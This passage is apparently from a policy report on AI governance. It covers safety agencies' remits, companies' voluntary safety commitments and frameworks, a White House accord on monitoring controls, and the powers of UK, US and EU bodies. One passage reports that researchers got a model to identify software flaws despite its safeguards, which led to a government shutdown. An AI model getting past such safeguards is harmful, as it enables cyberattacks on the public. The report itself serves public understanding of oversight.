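Even if somebody must deal with companies' incentives, it need not be the safety agency, and most of the writers behind this argument do not say that it should be. Lazar and Nelson were concerned with what safety includes. In a passage quoted in Albergotti's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (2024), they wrote that technologies left unchecked serve "power and profit" at the expense of rights and democracy, and that making AI safe means protecting those values too. Lazar developed the point at a Stanford meeting in November 2023, saying that safety requires understanding incentives and who holds power, according to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024). This is a research programme that several different institutions could act on.

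The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted all of Britain's existing regulators to have a common set of AI powers. It also suggested an independent advisory body modelled on the UK's Committee on Climate Change, which answers to Parliament rather than ministers. In a November 2023 commentary for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, Georg Riekeles and Max von Thun called the dominant companies the biggest threat to safety. They looked mainly to competition authorities and EU law for a remedy.

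Schaake's reasoning supports stronger oversight by many regulators at least as well as it supports one new agency. Her book *The Tech Coup* (2024) describes how technology companies have taken over decisions that belong to elected governments. She told Hendrix that antitrust and liability address this problem only indirectly, and that laws should set principles and give enforcers wide discretion. But she also said that every regulator needs to understand technology, since it now runs through health care, education and transport. In 2025 she and von Thun recommended strictly enforcing Europe's existing competition and AI laws (von Thun and Schaake, *Europe's Tech Sovereignty Demands More Than Competitiveness*).

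Wheeler does want a new agency. In Brookings' *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency* (2023), he observed that the FTC's main statute dates from 1914 and argued that separate decisions by separate regulators do not add up to a national policy. In *Former FCC Chair Tom Wheeler on AI Regulation*, a 2024 podcast by Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues, he said that today's agencies lack the culture, structure and staff for the job. Blair Levin, a former FCC chief of staff, called the government "dumb and stupid when it comes to AI", according to Broadband Breakfast's *New Expert Agency May Be Necessary to Regulate Digital Economy, Say Panelists*.

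Others have also proposed the kind of agency Wheeler wants. *A Research Agenda to Inform Policy Design for a New Digital Regulator* (Lenhart and Ramzanali, 2026) lists more than 20 papers, books, articles and bills that propose one for the United States or analyse the idea. In February 2026, Lenhart and Ramzanali brought together many of the people who wrote them. The agenda that followed still leaves open most of the hard questions about the agency's remit: which industries it should cover, who should pay for it, how to keep it from serving the industry, and which of its privacy and competition powers would conflict.

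### Powers over the business

Access to information would be the least intrusive power. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes letting regulators demand details of a company's people, policies, practices, data and models, and require the company to publish some of them. An agency interested in business models might ask for revenue by product, the length of users' conversations, the targets that determine managers' bonuses, and any contract that fixes a release date. This would weaken the incentive to hide a fault, though it would not make the fault less profitable. It could also clear companies of blame. In *Former European Parliament member and tech critic talks AI* (Albergotti, 2024), Schaake said that more transparency might show that people overestimate the effect of disinformation on public health.

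Even a narrow agency may need to see some of a company's accounts. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest rules that apply to any company spending more than $1 billion a year on developing general-purpose AI. They prefer this threshold to one based on the computing power used in training, which would probably have missed o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding. Companies might try to spread the spending over several subsidiaries, and only an agency that could see the whole group's accounts would notice.

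Conflict-of-interest rules would apply to individuals. A manager whose bonus depends on a launch has a reason to approve it, and an outside tester who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. An agency could forbid such bonuses for whoever signs off a model's safety, and could choose the testers itself while the company paid them. But people with no ties to the industry are scarce, so a strict ban on financial ties could exclude many of those who understand these models best. Schaake complains that technology companies sponsor universities and think tanks. Brookings, which publishes Wheeler's attacks on "Big AI", discloses that Google and Meta are among its donors, though it says they had no influence on his findings.

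Limits on product design would remove companies' reward for building a particular feature. Under Wheeler's plan, the agency would identify a risk, have industry experts help write a code of conduct, decide whether the code was good enough, and penalise companies that broke it. A code for companion chatbots could forbid replies that make users feel guilty for saying goodbye. Since the code would bind every app, no company would lose users to a rival by obeying it. Flattery would be harder to restrict, because users like it and the line between tact and flattery is unclear.

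Broad rules on design and use can also apply to activities that nobody meant to restrict. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite HB 1709, a Texas bill under consideration until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that affected decisions about jobs, loans or health care. An employer that posted a job advertisement on social media might have needed both, because an algorithm decides who sees it.

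Separating businesses would be the most far-reaching measure. Riekeles and von Thun want competition authorities to investigate deals between large technology companies and AI start-ups, such as Microsoft's $13 billion partnership with OpenAI, and to break them up where necessary. Wheeler would begin by making companies that control computing power or models sell access to everyone on fair terms. In December 2025 he warned that three companies control two-thirds of AI computing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025). Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) add in *To Unleash AI Innovation, Stop Model Providers from Picking the Winners* that whoever controls this infrastructure may decide who gets to build the applications that matter.

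These remedies would reduce a company's incentive to favour its own products and shut out competitors. Their effect on safety is much less certain. More competitors could mean a faster race, in which each company loses more by waiting. A company with fewer rivals could test for longer, although it would have less reason to please its customers. Wheeler replies that open access has to come first because nobody can audit a system they cannot see or test. But a law can give inspectors access without giving it to competitors. There may be good economic reasons to separate these businesses, but separating them has weaker support as a safety measure than the other powers do.

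Riekeles and von Thun accept that even a competitive market would have few makers of large models, because training the models costs so much. They therefore also propose giving these companies a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest, and they credit the idea partly to Zingales. This would reduce the temptation to steer users towards advertisers' products. It could do less for people who don't use the models, depending on whom the duty protected. A company that owed loyalty only to its users might even have had a reason not to report the Tumbler Ridge shooter.

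Liability and insurance are the most direct ways to address harm to outsiders. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes legal liability all along the supply chain, from the developer of a model to the businesses that use it. Compulsory insurance could then cover damages that a company can't afford to pay. The hypothetical company that stood to gain $200 million by releasing a model early would face a fair premium of about $500 million, so it would do better to wait. But insurers would need good technical tests to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened.

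Governments can also reward caution. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* recommends tax credits and government purchasing, which impose no compliance costs and so might pass a legislature that rejects stricter rules. A subsidy makes a precaution cheaper for companies that want to take it, but the rest can decline the money.

### The case for a narrow remit

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for more than a decade that AI could cause human extinction, told Albergotti that preventing extinction and making bank loans fair are different problems and need different names. Albergotti agrees and compares AI safety with the work of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which protects workers from physical harm. He thinks the agency would do all of its work worse if it also had to prevent discrimination, retrain people who had lost their jobs and cut carbon emissions. A wide remit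 can also draw an agency into party politics. An attendee at a White House advisory committee's discussion in March 2024 worried that conservatives would come to see AI safety as "woke AI", and that work on biological weapons would suffer too.

Nelson replied that researchers and companies' own safety teams had always used the term broadly, and that the UK had narrowed it. She said US policy at the time also covered young people's mental health, fraud against the elderly and the surveillance of workers, and that addressing each of these had some support in both parties.

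This disagreement is mostly about which harms an agency should address. Whether it should consider business models is a separate question about how far it may investigate the causes of those harms. An agency responsible only for catastrophes could reasonably ask whether a computing contract had led a company to rush a release, while ignoring what an image generator draws. Albergotti's comparison is a good reason to keep the list of harms short, but it does not show that the agency should ignore their commercial causes.

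The practical arguments for a narrow body are more persuasive. A company may be more willing to show an unreleased model to a team of scientists than to an authority that could fine it or break it up. Scientists who only give advice can also work faster than officials who must defend every order in court. Experts are also scarce. Ball and Ramakrishnan want regulators to concentrate on the largest developers because few people in government understand the technology. Schaake described the EU's efforts to staff its AI Office as "a bit of a rocky road", partly because of pay.

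An agency with a wider remit would also cost more. In 2022 Britain's nuclear regulator spent about £90 million and had 671 staff, while Ofcom, which regulates communications, spent £154 million and had 1,102, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute. The government committed £100 million over 18 months, or about £67 million a year, to its Frontier AI Taskforce, the forerunner of the AI Security Institute. That is respectable for a team of specialists but less than half of what Ofcom spent.

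Other authorities already deal with business conduct. "There is no AI exception to the laws on the books," Lina Khan said when she chaired the FTC. In Europe, the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest technology companies, is turning into an indirect way to govern AI, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement Spotlight Spring 2026*. In its March 2026 AI framework, the White House told Congress to rely on existing sectoral rules and industry-led standards rather than create a new regulator, according to Tech Policy Press' *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis*. A safety agency with power over business conduct might contradict existing authorities. For example, a competition authority may want a company to open its models to rivals while the safety agency wants access restricted. Putting both powers in one agency would avoid contradictory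 orders, but officials might then settle the conflict in private.

A narrow remit works only if another body has real power over what it leaves out. When the UK narrowed its institute's work, Kyle said his department would deal with bias through programmes such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which helps develop solutions but is no substitute for a regulator. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he was "deeply concerned" that the UK institute would no longer pay any attention to bias, LBC reported.

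On balance, a safety agency should focus on a short list of serious harms, with the power to see any business information relevant to them and a say in insurance requirements. Competition authorities can keep the power to break companies up. People who favor a narrow role for the agency would get most of what they want, though companies might cooperate less once they had to open their accounts.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

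Investigators could establish how often testing the model would have prevented a serious incident. They would take a representative set of incidents and ask whether a competent tester could have found each fault before release, or whether the cause was a commercial decision that no test would reveal. The best-known cases include both a fault that was easy to test for, GPT-4o's flattery, and a decision that wasn't, OpenAI's choice not to call the police, but famous cases are a poor sample. If testing could have prevented nine incidents in ten, an agency would have little reason to look into companies' finances.

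OpenAI's advertising offers a more direct test of whether business models change behaviour. If the company chose at random which users saw the first advertisements, a researcher with access to the data could compare their conversations with those of similar users who saw none. Longer conversations, more flattery or more recommendations of advertisers' products among users who saw advertisements would support widening the agency's remit to include business models. If nothing changed, fears about advertising would look exaggerated, at least for the period studied. Only OpenAI has the data, so an agency would need the power to demand it.

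The supposed advantages of a narrow body can also be measured. Kyle said that partnerships with companies helped the UK's institute but gave no figures. Useful figures would include how many models it tested before release, how many days it had for each, how long its experts stayed, and how often a company changed or delayed a model because of what they found. Comparing these with the same figures for the EU's AI Office, which can use legal powers, would help show whether companies cooperate less with a body that can punish them.

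## Have the companies kept their own safety promises?

A public body that cannot give orders has to rely largely on companies' promises. Since 2023, the leading AI companies have made safety promises to the Biden White House, to governments at a summit in Seoul and, in September 2026, to the Trump White House. They have kept many of the easier ones, but several have weakened the most demanding one, to stop work on a model if they could not make it safe.

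### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. These included testing their models for dangerous abilities, reporting publicly on what the models could do, and protecting the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in 2024.

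In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for the answers in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%.

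All 16 companies had described their models' capabilities, which also helps them market the models. Eleven scored zero on protecting model weights. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, because they had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Only Google and Inflection, a start-up, could show that their trust and safety teams had real authority.

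A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, which does not prove that the company broke it. The companies had not promised to publish evidence for most of the commitments, and they may have good reasons to keep quiet about security. Some points, however, were easy to earn. Many companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated pictures and sound although they made no models that produce either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

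It is also unclear whether the promises changed what the companies did, because a company that would have tested its models anyway gets the same score as one that started testing to keep its promise. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were already closer to the first group's normal business.

### The Seoul commitments

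Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds, the levels of risk the company would consider intolerable, and explain what the company would do if a model reached them. In the extreme case, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

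It is easier to check whether a company has published a document than whether it has empowered a team. Most of the original sixteen companies had not fully kept the promise by the deadline, according to the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025). *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) pointed out that eight of the twenty signatories still had no framework in November 2025. Two of them, France's Mistral and China's Z.ai, still had none in the summer of 2026.

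The existing frameworks commit companies to less than they seem to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. Low scores were likely because those industries have had decades to develop their methods, but a company that copied the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

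Much of the problem is vague wording. Most of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and often did not make clear who would make the final decision. If a company has promised only to consider a pause, nobody can show that it broke the promise by carrying on. Every company also scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. However, these scores rate the written frameworks, so a company that is careful in practice would still score badly if its framework were vague.

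### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. The index covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. Seven outside experts graded nine companies using evidence on 37 indicators, from safety tests to the treatment of whistleblowers. Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4. OpenAI scored 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. DeepSeek, Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI failed.

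OpenAI's C in the index is consistent with its 83% for the White House commitments. Wang and colleagues checked whether companies had done what they promised in 2023, while the index measures whether their safety work is good enough. The experts gave no company more than a D+ on controlling future AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

The grades depend heavily on judgement, since each expert decided how to weight each indicator. The institute could not verify what companies told it, and four of the nine did not answer its survey. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, which measures the company's opinions more than its safety work. Mistral, which lets people download and modify its models, said the method did not suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

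The index covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, so the grades do not reflect the attack on Hugging Face in July. But OpenAI had already disclosed in the survey that outside testers finished their work only after a period of broad use inside the company. It also said it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident, although California law now obliges it to report some.

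### Who can overrule whom

According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. Between 2024 and 2026, all four also reversed earlier bans on military use. They could do this because the people who make such promises can usually change them.

From 2023 to 2025, Anthropic said in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it would not train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. In February 2026, a new version replaced this pledge with recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic did not commit to following alone. Whether it would consider a pause now depended partly on what competitors did. Just Security reported that Anthropic's chief scientist said unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

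Competition between the companies gives this argument some force, but it also means the promise is weakest when the public needs it most. Anthropic did publish the change and its reasons. The Seoul text allows signatories to change their approach if they publicly explain why (ETO AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024), so a company can weaken its promise without clearly breaking it.

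Anthropic's trust could in principle appoint directors who would restore the old policy. But the trust can't directly veto a model's release, and the founders and employees can overrule it. Customers and citizens have no say in these decisions.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and from 2019 raised money through a subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, but he returned within five days after almost all the staff threatened to leave. A year later OpenAI proposed a new structure that would have ended the nonprofit's control, saying that it needed far more capital and that investors wanted ordinary shares. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it agreed to keep the nonprofit in control.

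OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 removed the limit on investors' returns and turned the business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Its safety and security committee can halt the release of a model. Formally, this is a stronger power than any that Anthropic's trust holds. However, nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure took effect, and the committee's decisions are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how often it has overruled the managers. OpenAI's leaders can also override its internal Safety Advisory Group, and the index recommends removing this power.

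Meta's Oversight Board can overrule Meta, but only on what people post. When Meta took down a Taiwanese government video that warned about scams, the board reversed the decision and Meta complied. The board's wider recommendations do not bind the company. The board could not stop Meta from cutting back its content moderation, which the company justified as a defence of free speech. The founding member who wrote in Just Security has publicly denounced that change. Meta is still the board's only funder, although the board now chooses its own members. The board has no power over the release of AI models, and the index's reviewers noted that Meta's safety framework does not give even the company's own directors that power.

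### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, seventeen days after Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down, President Trump and six executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

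The companies agreed to four layers of checks, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) sets out:

1. Internal controls monitor models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any faults.
3. An independent external auditor assesses the controls as well.
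4. An independent committee of the company's board of directors oversees the work and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

On 3 December administration officials and the six companies set the first deadlines, CNA reported. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance. No deadline has passed yet, so there is no record of whether the companies have met their commitments under the Accord.

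The Accord improves on the 2023 commitments in some ways. Wang and colleagues had recommended that future promises be more specific, fit the companies that make them and let the public check the results. The Accord specifies which body inside a company should do what, and it now has dates. It also calls for an outside audit of the controls. But the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish the findings or send them to the government. There is no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard notes, so two companies could pass audits of very different difficulty.

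The Accord also sets no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies understood they had to police themselves, according to CBS News. In Bovens's terms, the forum is part of the company it is supposed to judge. Independent directors may ask hard questions, but people outside the company who are harmed by a model will not hear the answers.

On 4 October Trump also announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and the head of the government's personnel office. They answer to Trump and his chief of staff, and have 120 days (until about the start of February) to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities. The force can ask the companies about their progress, but the Accord gives it no way to punish one that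 falls behind.

### The case for voluntary promises

Voluntary promises have advantages. Companies can make them in weeks, while a legislature may take years to pass a law, and the companies know their own models best. They can also try different methods before a government writes one into law, and can use the same method in countries with different legal systems.

Laws can also build on what companies have already written. Stelling and colleagues explain that developers can show they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires a safety framework, and that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. The Accord says that it may make sense "over time" to turn its measures into law. Congress is already considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill with many of the same elements.

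Good evidence supports this argument. Without the frameworks, lawmakers would have had fewer working examples to copy. But a law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less, unless it specifies what they must promise.

The evidence that voluntary promises restrain companies is weaker. Companies sometimes accept a large loss for safety. Anthropic kept its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons when the Pentagon penalised it, and OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1. But in both cases managers could have decided otherwise. In the same few weeks as the Pentagon dispute, competition led Anthropic to give up its unconditional promise to pause.

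The companies would also find it hard to arrange a joint slowdown themselves, because it could expose them to antitrust claims. According to Crowell & Moring, plaintiffs have already filed suits accusing them of coordinating to "pace" AI development. A law could bind all the companies in a country at once and spare them that risk.

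## What powers do existing public bodies have over AI companies?

The UK's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the EU's AI Office all study the most capable AI models, but only the AI Office can enforce a law against the companies that make them. The UK and US bodies test what companies choose to show them, and companies can legally ignore their findings.

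| | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | None of its own | None of its own | EU AI Act |
| Budget | £60 million in 2026/27 | About $15 million in 2026 | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| Unreleased models | Tests them if the company agrees | Tests them if the company agrees | Receives notices and safety reports |
| Can demand information | No | No | Yes |
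| Can fine | No | No | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Can stop a release | No | No | Can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model already on the market |

The AI Security Institute describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so ministers could close it without asking Parliament. CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Congress has never written CAISI's duties into law, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The AI Office is also part of a larger body, the European Commission, but it uses powers that the AI Act gives the Commission.

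Britain's technology department, DSIT, plans to spend £60 million a year on its institute until 2030. According to Transformer, the institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. A third of CAISI's money this year is a loan. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent the equivalent of CAISI's annual budget on computing about every seven hours. The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but some of them promote the use of AI rather than supervising companies.

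Both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. Britain did so in February, when it narrowed its institute's remit. In June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI. He told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, to assess foreign AI, and to guard against foreign rules that burden American companies. Neither body lost any legal powers, because neither had any. But CAISI became the industry's main contact in government as well as its examiner, and these roles can conflict.

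CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### What an access agreement allows

Under an access agreement, a company lets government scientists test a model, usually before its release. CAISI signed such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

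Companies often give CAISI a version of a model with its safeguards reduced or removed. Testing this version shows what a criminal could do after getting past the safeguards, while testing the finished product shows only what the model will do while they hold. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings and let experts from other agencies take part, which helps CAISI assess whether a model could assist with a weapon.

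The testers tell the company what they found, and the company decides what to do. NIST describes the results as "voluntary product improvements". These improvements can be substantial. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the UK institute has identified dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models both list several faults that the institute found. Transformer notes that they list none from CAISI, although CAISI may have reported faults that the companies did not publish.

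If a company refuses to fix a serious fault, an institute can warn ministers or other agencies. The UK institute is well placed to do this because its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre. CAISI has less influence, and in June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models, so it would need somebody more powerful to act on a private warning. The US government acted against a model that month, but largely without CAISI.

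### The June order

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Since at least the spring, the Trump administration had been considering pre-release tests of AI models. An early draft of its executive order would have made the tests mandatory, and a later draft asked for 90 days' access to the models, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

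Trump signed a milder version on 2 June. Under *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. The public release may come later still, since partners normally get a model first. The order does not mention CAISI by name.

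The order also rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence. Just Security argued that Trump could not lawfully have created one by this order anyway, because he would have needed an existing statute, which the order does not cite, or a new one from Congress.

### The export controls

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations for defensive work.

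Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the government barring all foreign nationals from using either model, including those working for Anthropic in the United States. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

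Export controls usually restrict sending goods or technology abroad, but American rules can also treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* calls the Commerce Department's Fable 5 directive the first known use of such powers for this purpose. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* says that export controls normally target a defined use, such as developing a weapon, and that the department did not tie its directive to one.

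Anthropic and the government disagreed about the danger and about who had been unreasonable. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government's letter gave no specific details and that other public models could find the same flaws. The company later reported that every model it tested, including a much weaker one of its own, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had a strong interest in this conclusion, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. An anonymous White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders cannot properly judge its case.

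The government's best technical experts had little influence on the shutdown, its most drastic decision about an AI model. CAISI seems to have tested the model days earlier, and officials briefed Fall on its abilities. But according to Transformer, the decision came out of a struggle among the president's advisers, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and David Sacks.

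Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were very strong. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, nineteen days after the shutdown.

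Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. The two sides negotiated these terms in private, as the Atlantic Council complains, so the next company cannot tell what the government would require of it.

### Does this amount to licensing?

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials, and said it was doing so at the government's request. OpenAI said it did not want this to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

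*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the order, the export controls and the limited release of GPT-5.6 together amount to a licensing system, though none of them would alone. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, made the same complaint on the day of OpenAI's limited release.

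For models with strong hacking abilities, "licensing" describes the pressure on companies in June and July better than "voluntary" does, because a company that has just watched the government switch off a rival's best product will find it hard to refuse a request. The case against calling this licensing is that no law required OpenAI to wait, and the government acted against Fable 5 only after its release. Two episodes in one month may also reflect a panic about cyberattacks more than a settled policy.

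In one respect, a licence would serve companies and citizens better than the White House framework for testing AI models, because applicants usually know the criteria, receive reasons for the decision and can appeal. The administration finished the framework in August but did not publish it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that when the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records, officials withheld all 60 pages they had found, including a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".

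Some of this secrecy is justified, because publishing a hacking test would help companies train their models to pass it and might help attackers too. But *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) notes that export rules have long made the technical thresholds for encryption and computer hardware public, while the government's assessments stay classified. Officials could do the same here by telling companies which abilities trigger a review.

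Without public criteria, nobody can check whether the government treats companies equally. The administration was already in court with Anthropic over its "supply-chain risk" label when it shut down Fable 5. The Center for American Progress accepts that the shutdown may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It worries that a president could use such a power to hold back one company's model while letting through a competitor's, without the public ever learning why. Anthropic says that government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a fair and open process set out in law.

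In Bovens's terms, the companies now answer to a forum that can question them and impose serious consequences, but that forum hardly has to explain itself to anyone else.

### When testers lose access

The American arrangements also affected Britain. In September 2026 Politico reported, citing two anonymous sources, that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK institute until the US government had tested them. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, the institute confirmed in a letter that Anthropic had given nobody outside the United States access to Mythos 5.1.

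On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported this as the end of an American block on all foreign testers. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers never confirmed so wide a loss of access, and the institute's letter confirms it for only one model. Narayan still warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

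The institute had no legal remedy. When a company declines to share a model, the institute can ask again, or ministers can raise the matter with the company or with Washington, as they did that autumn. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory powers to access models and of a power to stop dangerous systems among the gaps in British policy.

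A British law might not have helped much in September, though. If the US government forbids a company to share a model and Britain orders it to, the company can't obey both. Britain could threaten to keep the finished product off its market, but that would also harm British businesses. A legal power would help more against a company that was free to share its model but reluctant to do so.

The government has promised to amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. This would give officials information after something has gone wrong, but not the right to test a model beforehand. It is not yet clear which companies would have to report.

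### The European Union

The EU AI Act sets duties for companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever those companies are based. Since 2 August 2025, they have had to document their models, give information to the businesses that build on them, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data.

Companies have further duties for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has such a risk if more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations were used to train it, and the largest models exceed this. Companies must test models with systemic risk for serious dangers, reduce those dangers, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will, so the Commission may hear about a model while it is still in training.

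The Commission could not punish anyone for breaking these rules until its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the rules took effect. For models already on the market in August 2025, companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, but it did not propose changing these dates for general-purpose models.

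An investigation can go through several stages:

1. The AI Office asks the company for documents and other information (Article 91).
2. If these are not enough to judge whether the company is complying, or if the Office is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access to the model, including its source code (Article 92).
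3. The Commission can require the company to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93).
4. It can fine a company that breaks the rules, withholds information, refuses access or ignores a required measure (Article 101). The company can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

The possible fines are large enough to affect a decision about a release. For a company with a yearly turnover of $50 billion, a 3% fine would be $1.5 billion, far more than the $200 million that the imaginary company stood to gain by releasing its model early. But the Commission has held this power for only four months, too short a time to show how firmly it will use it.

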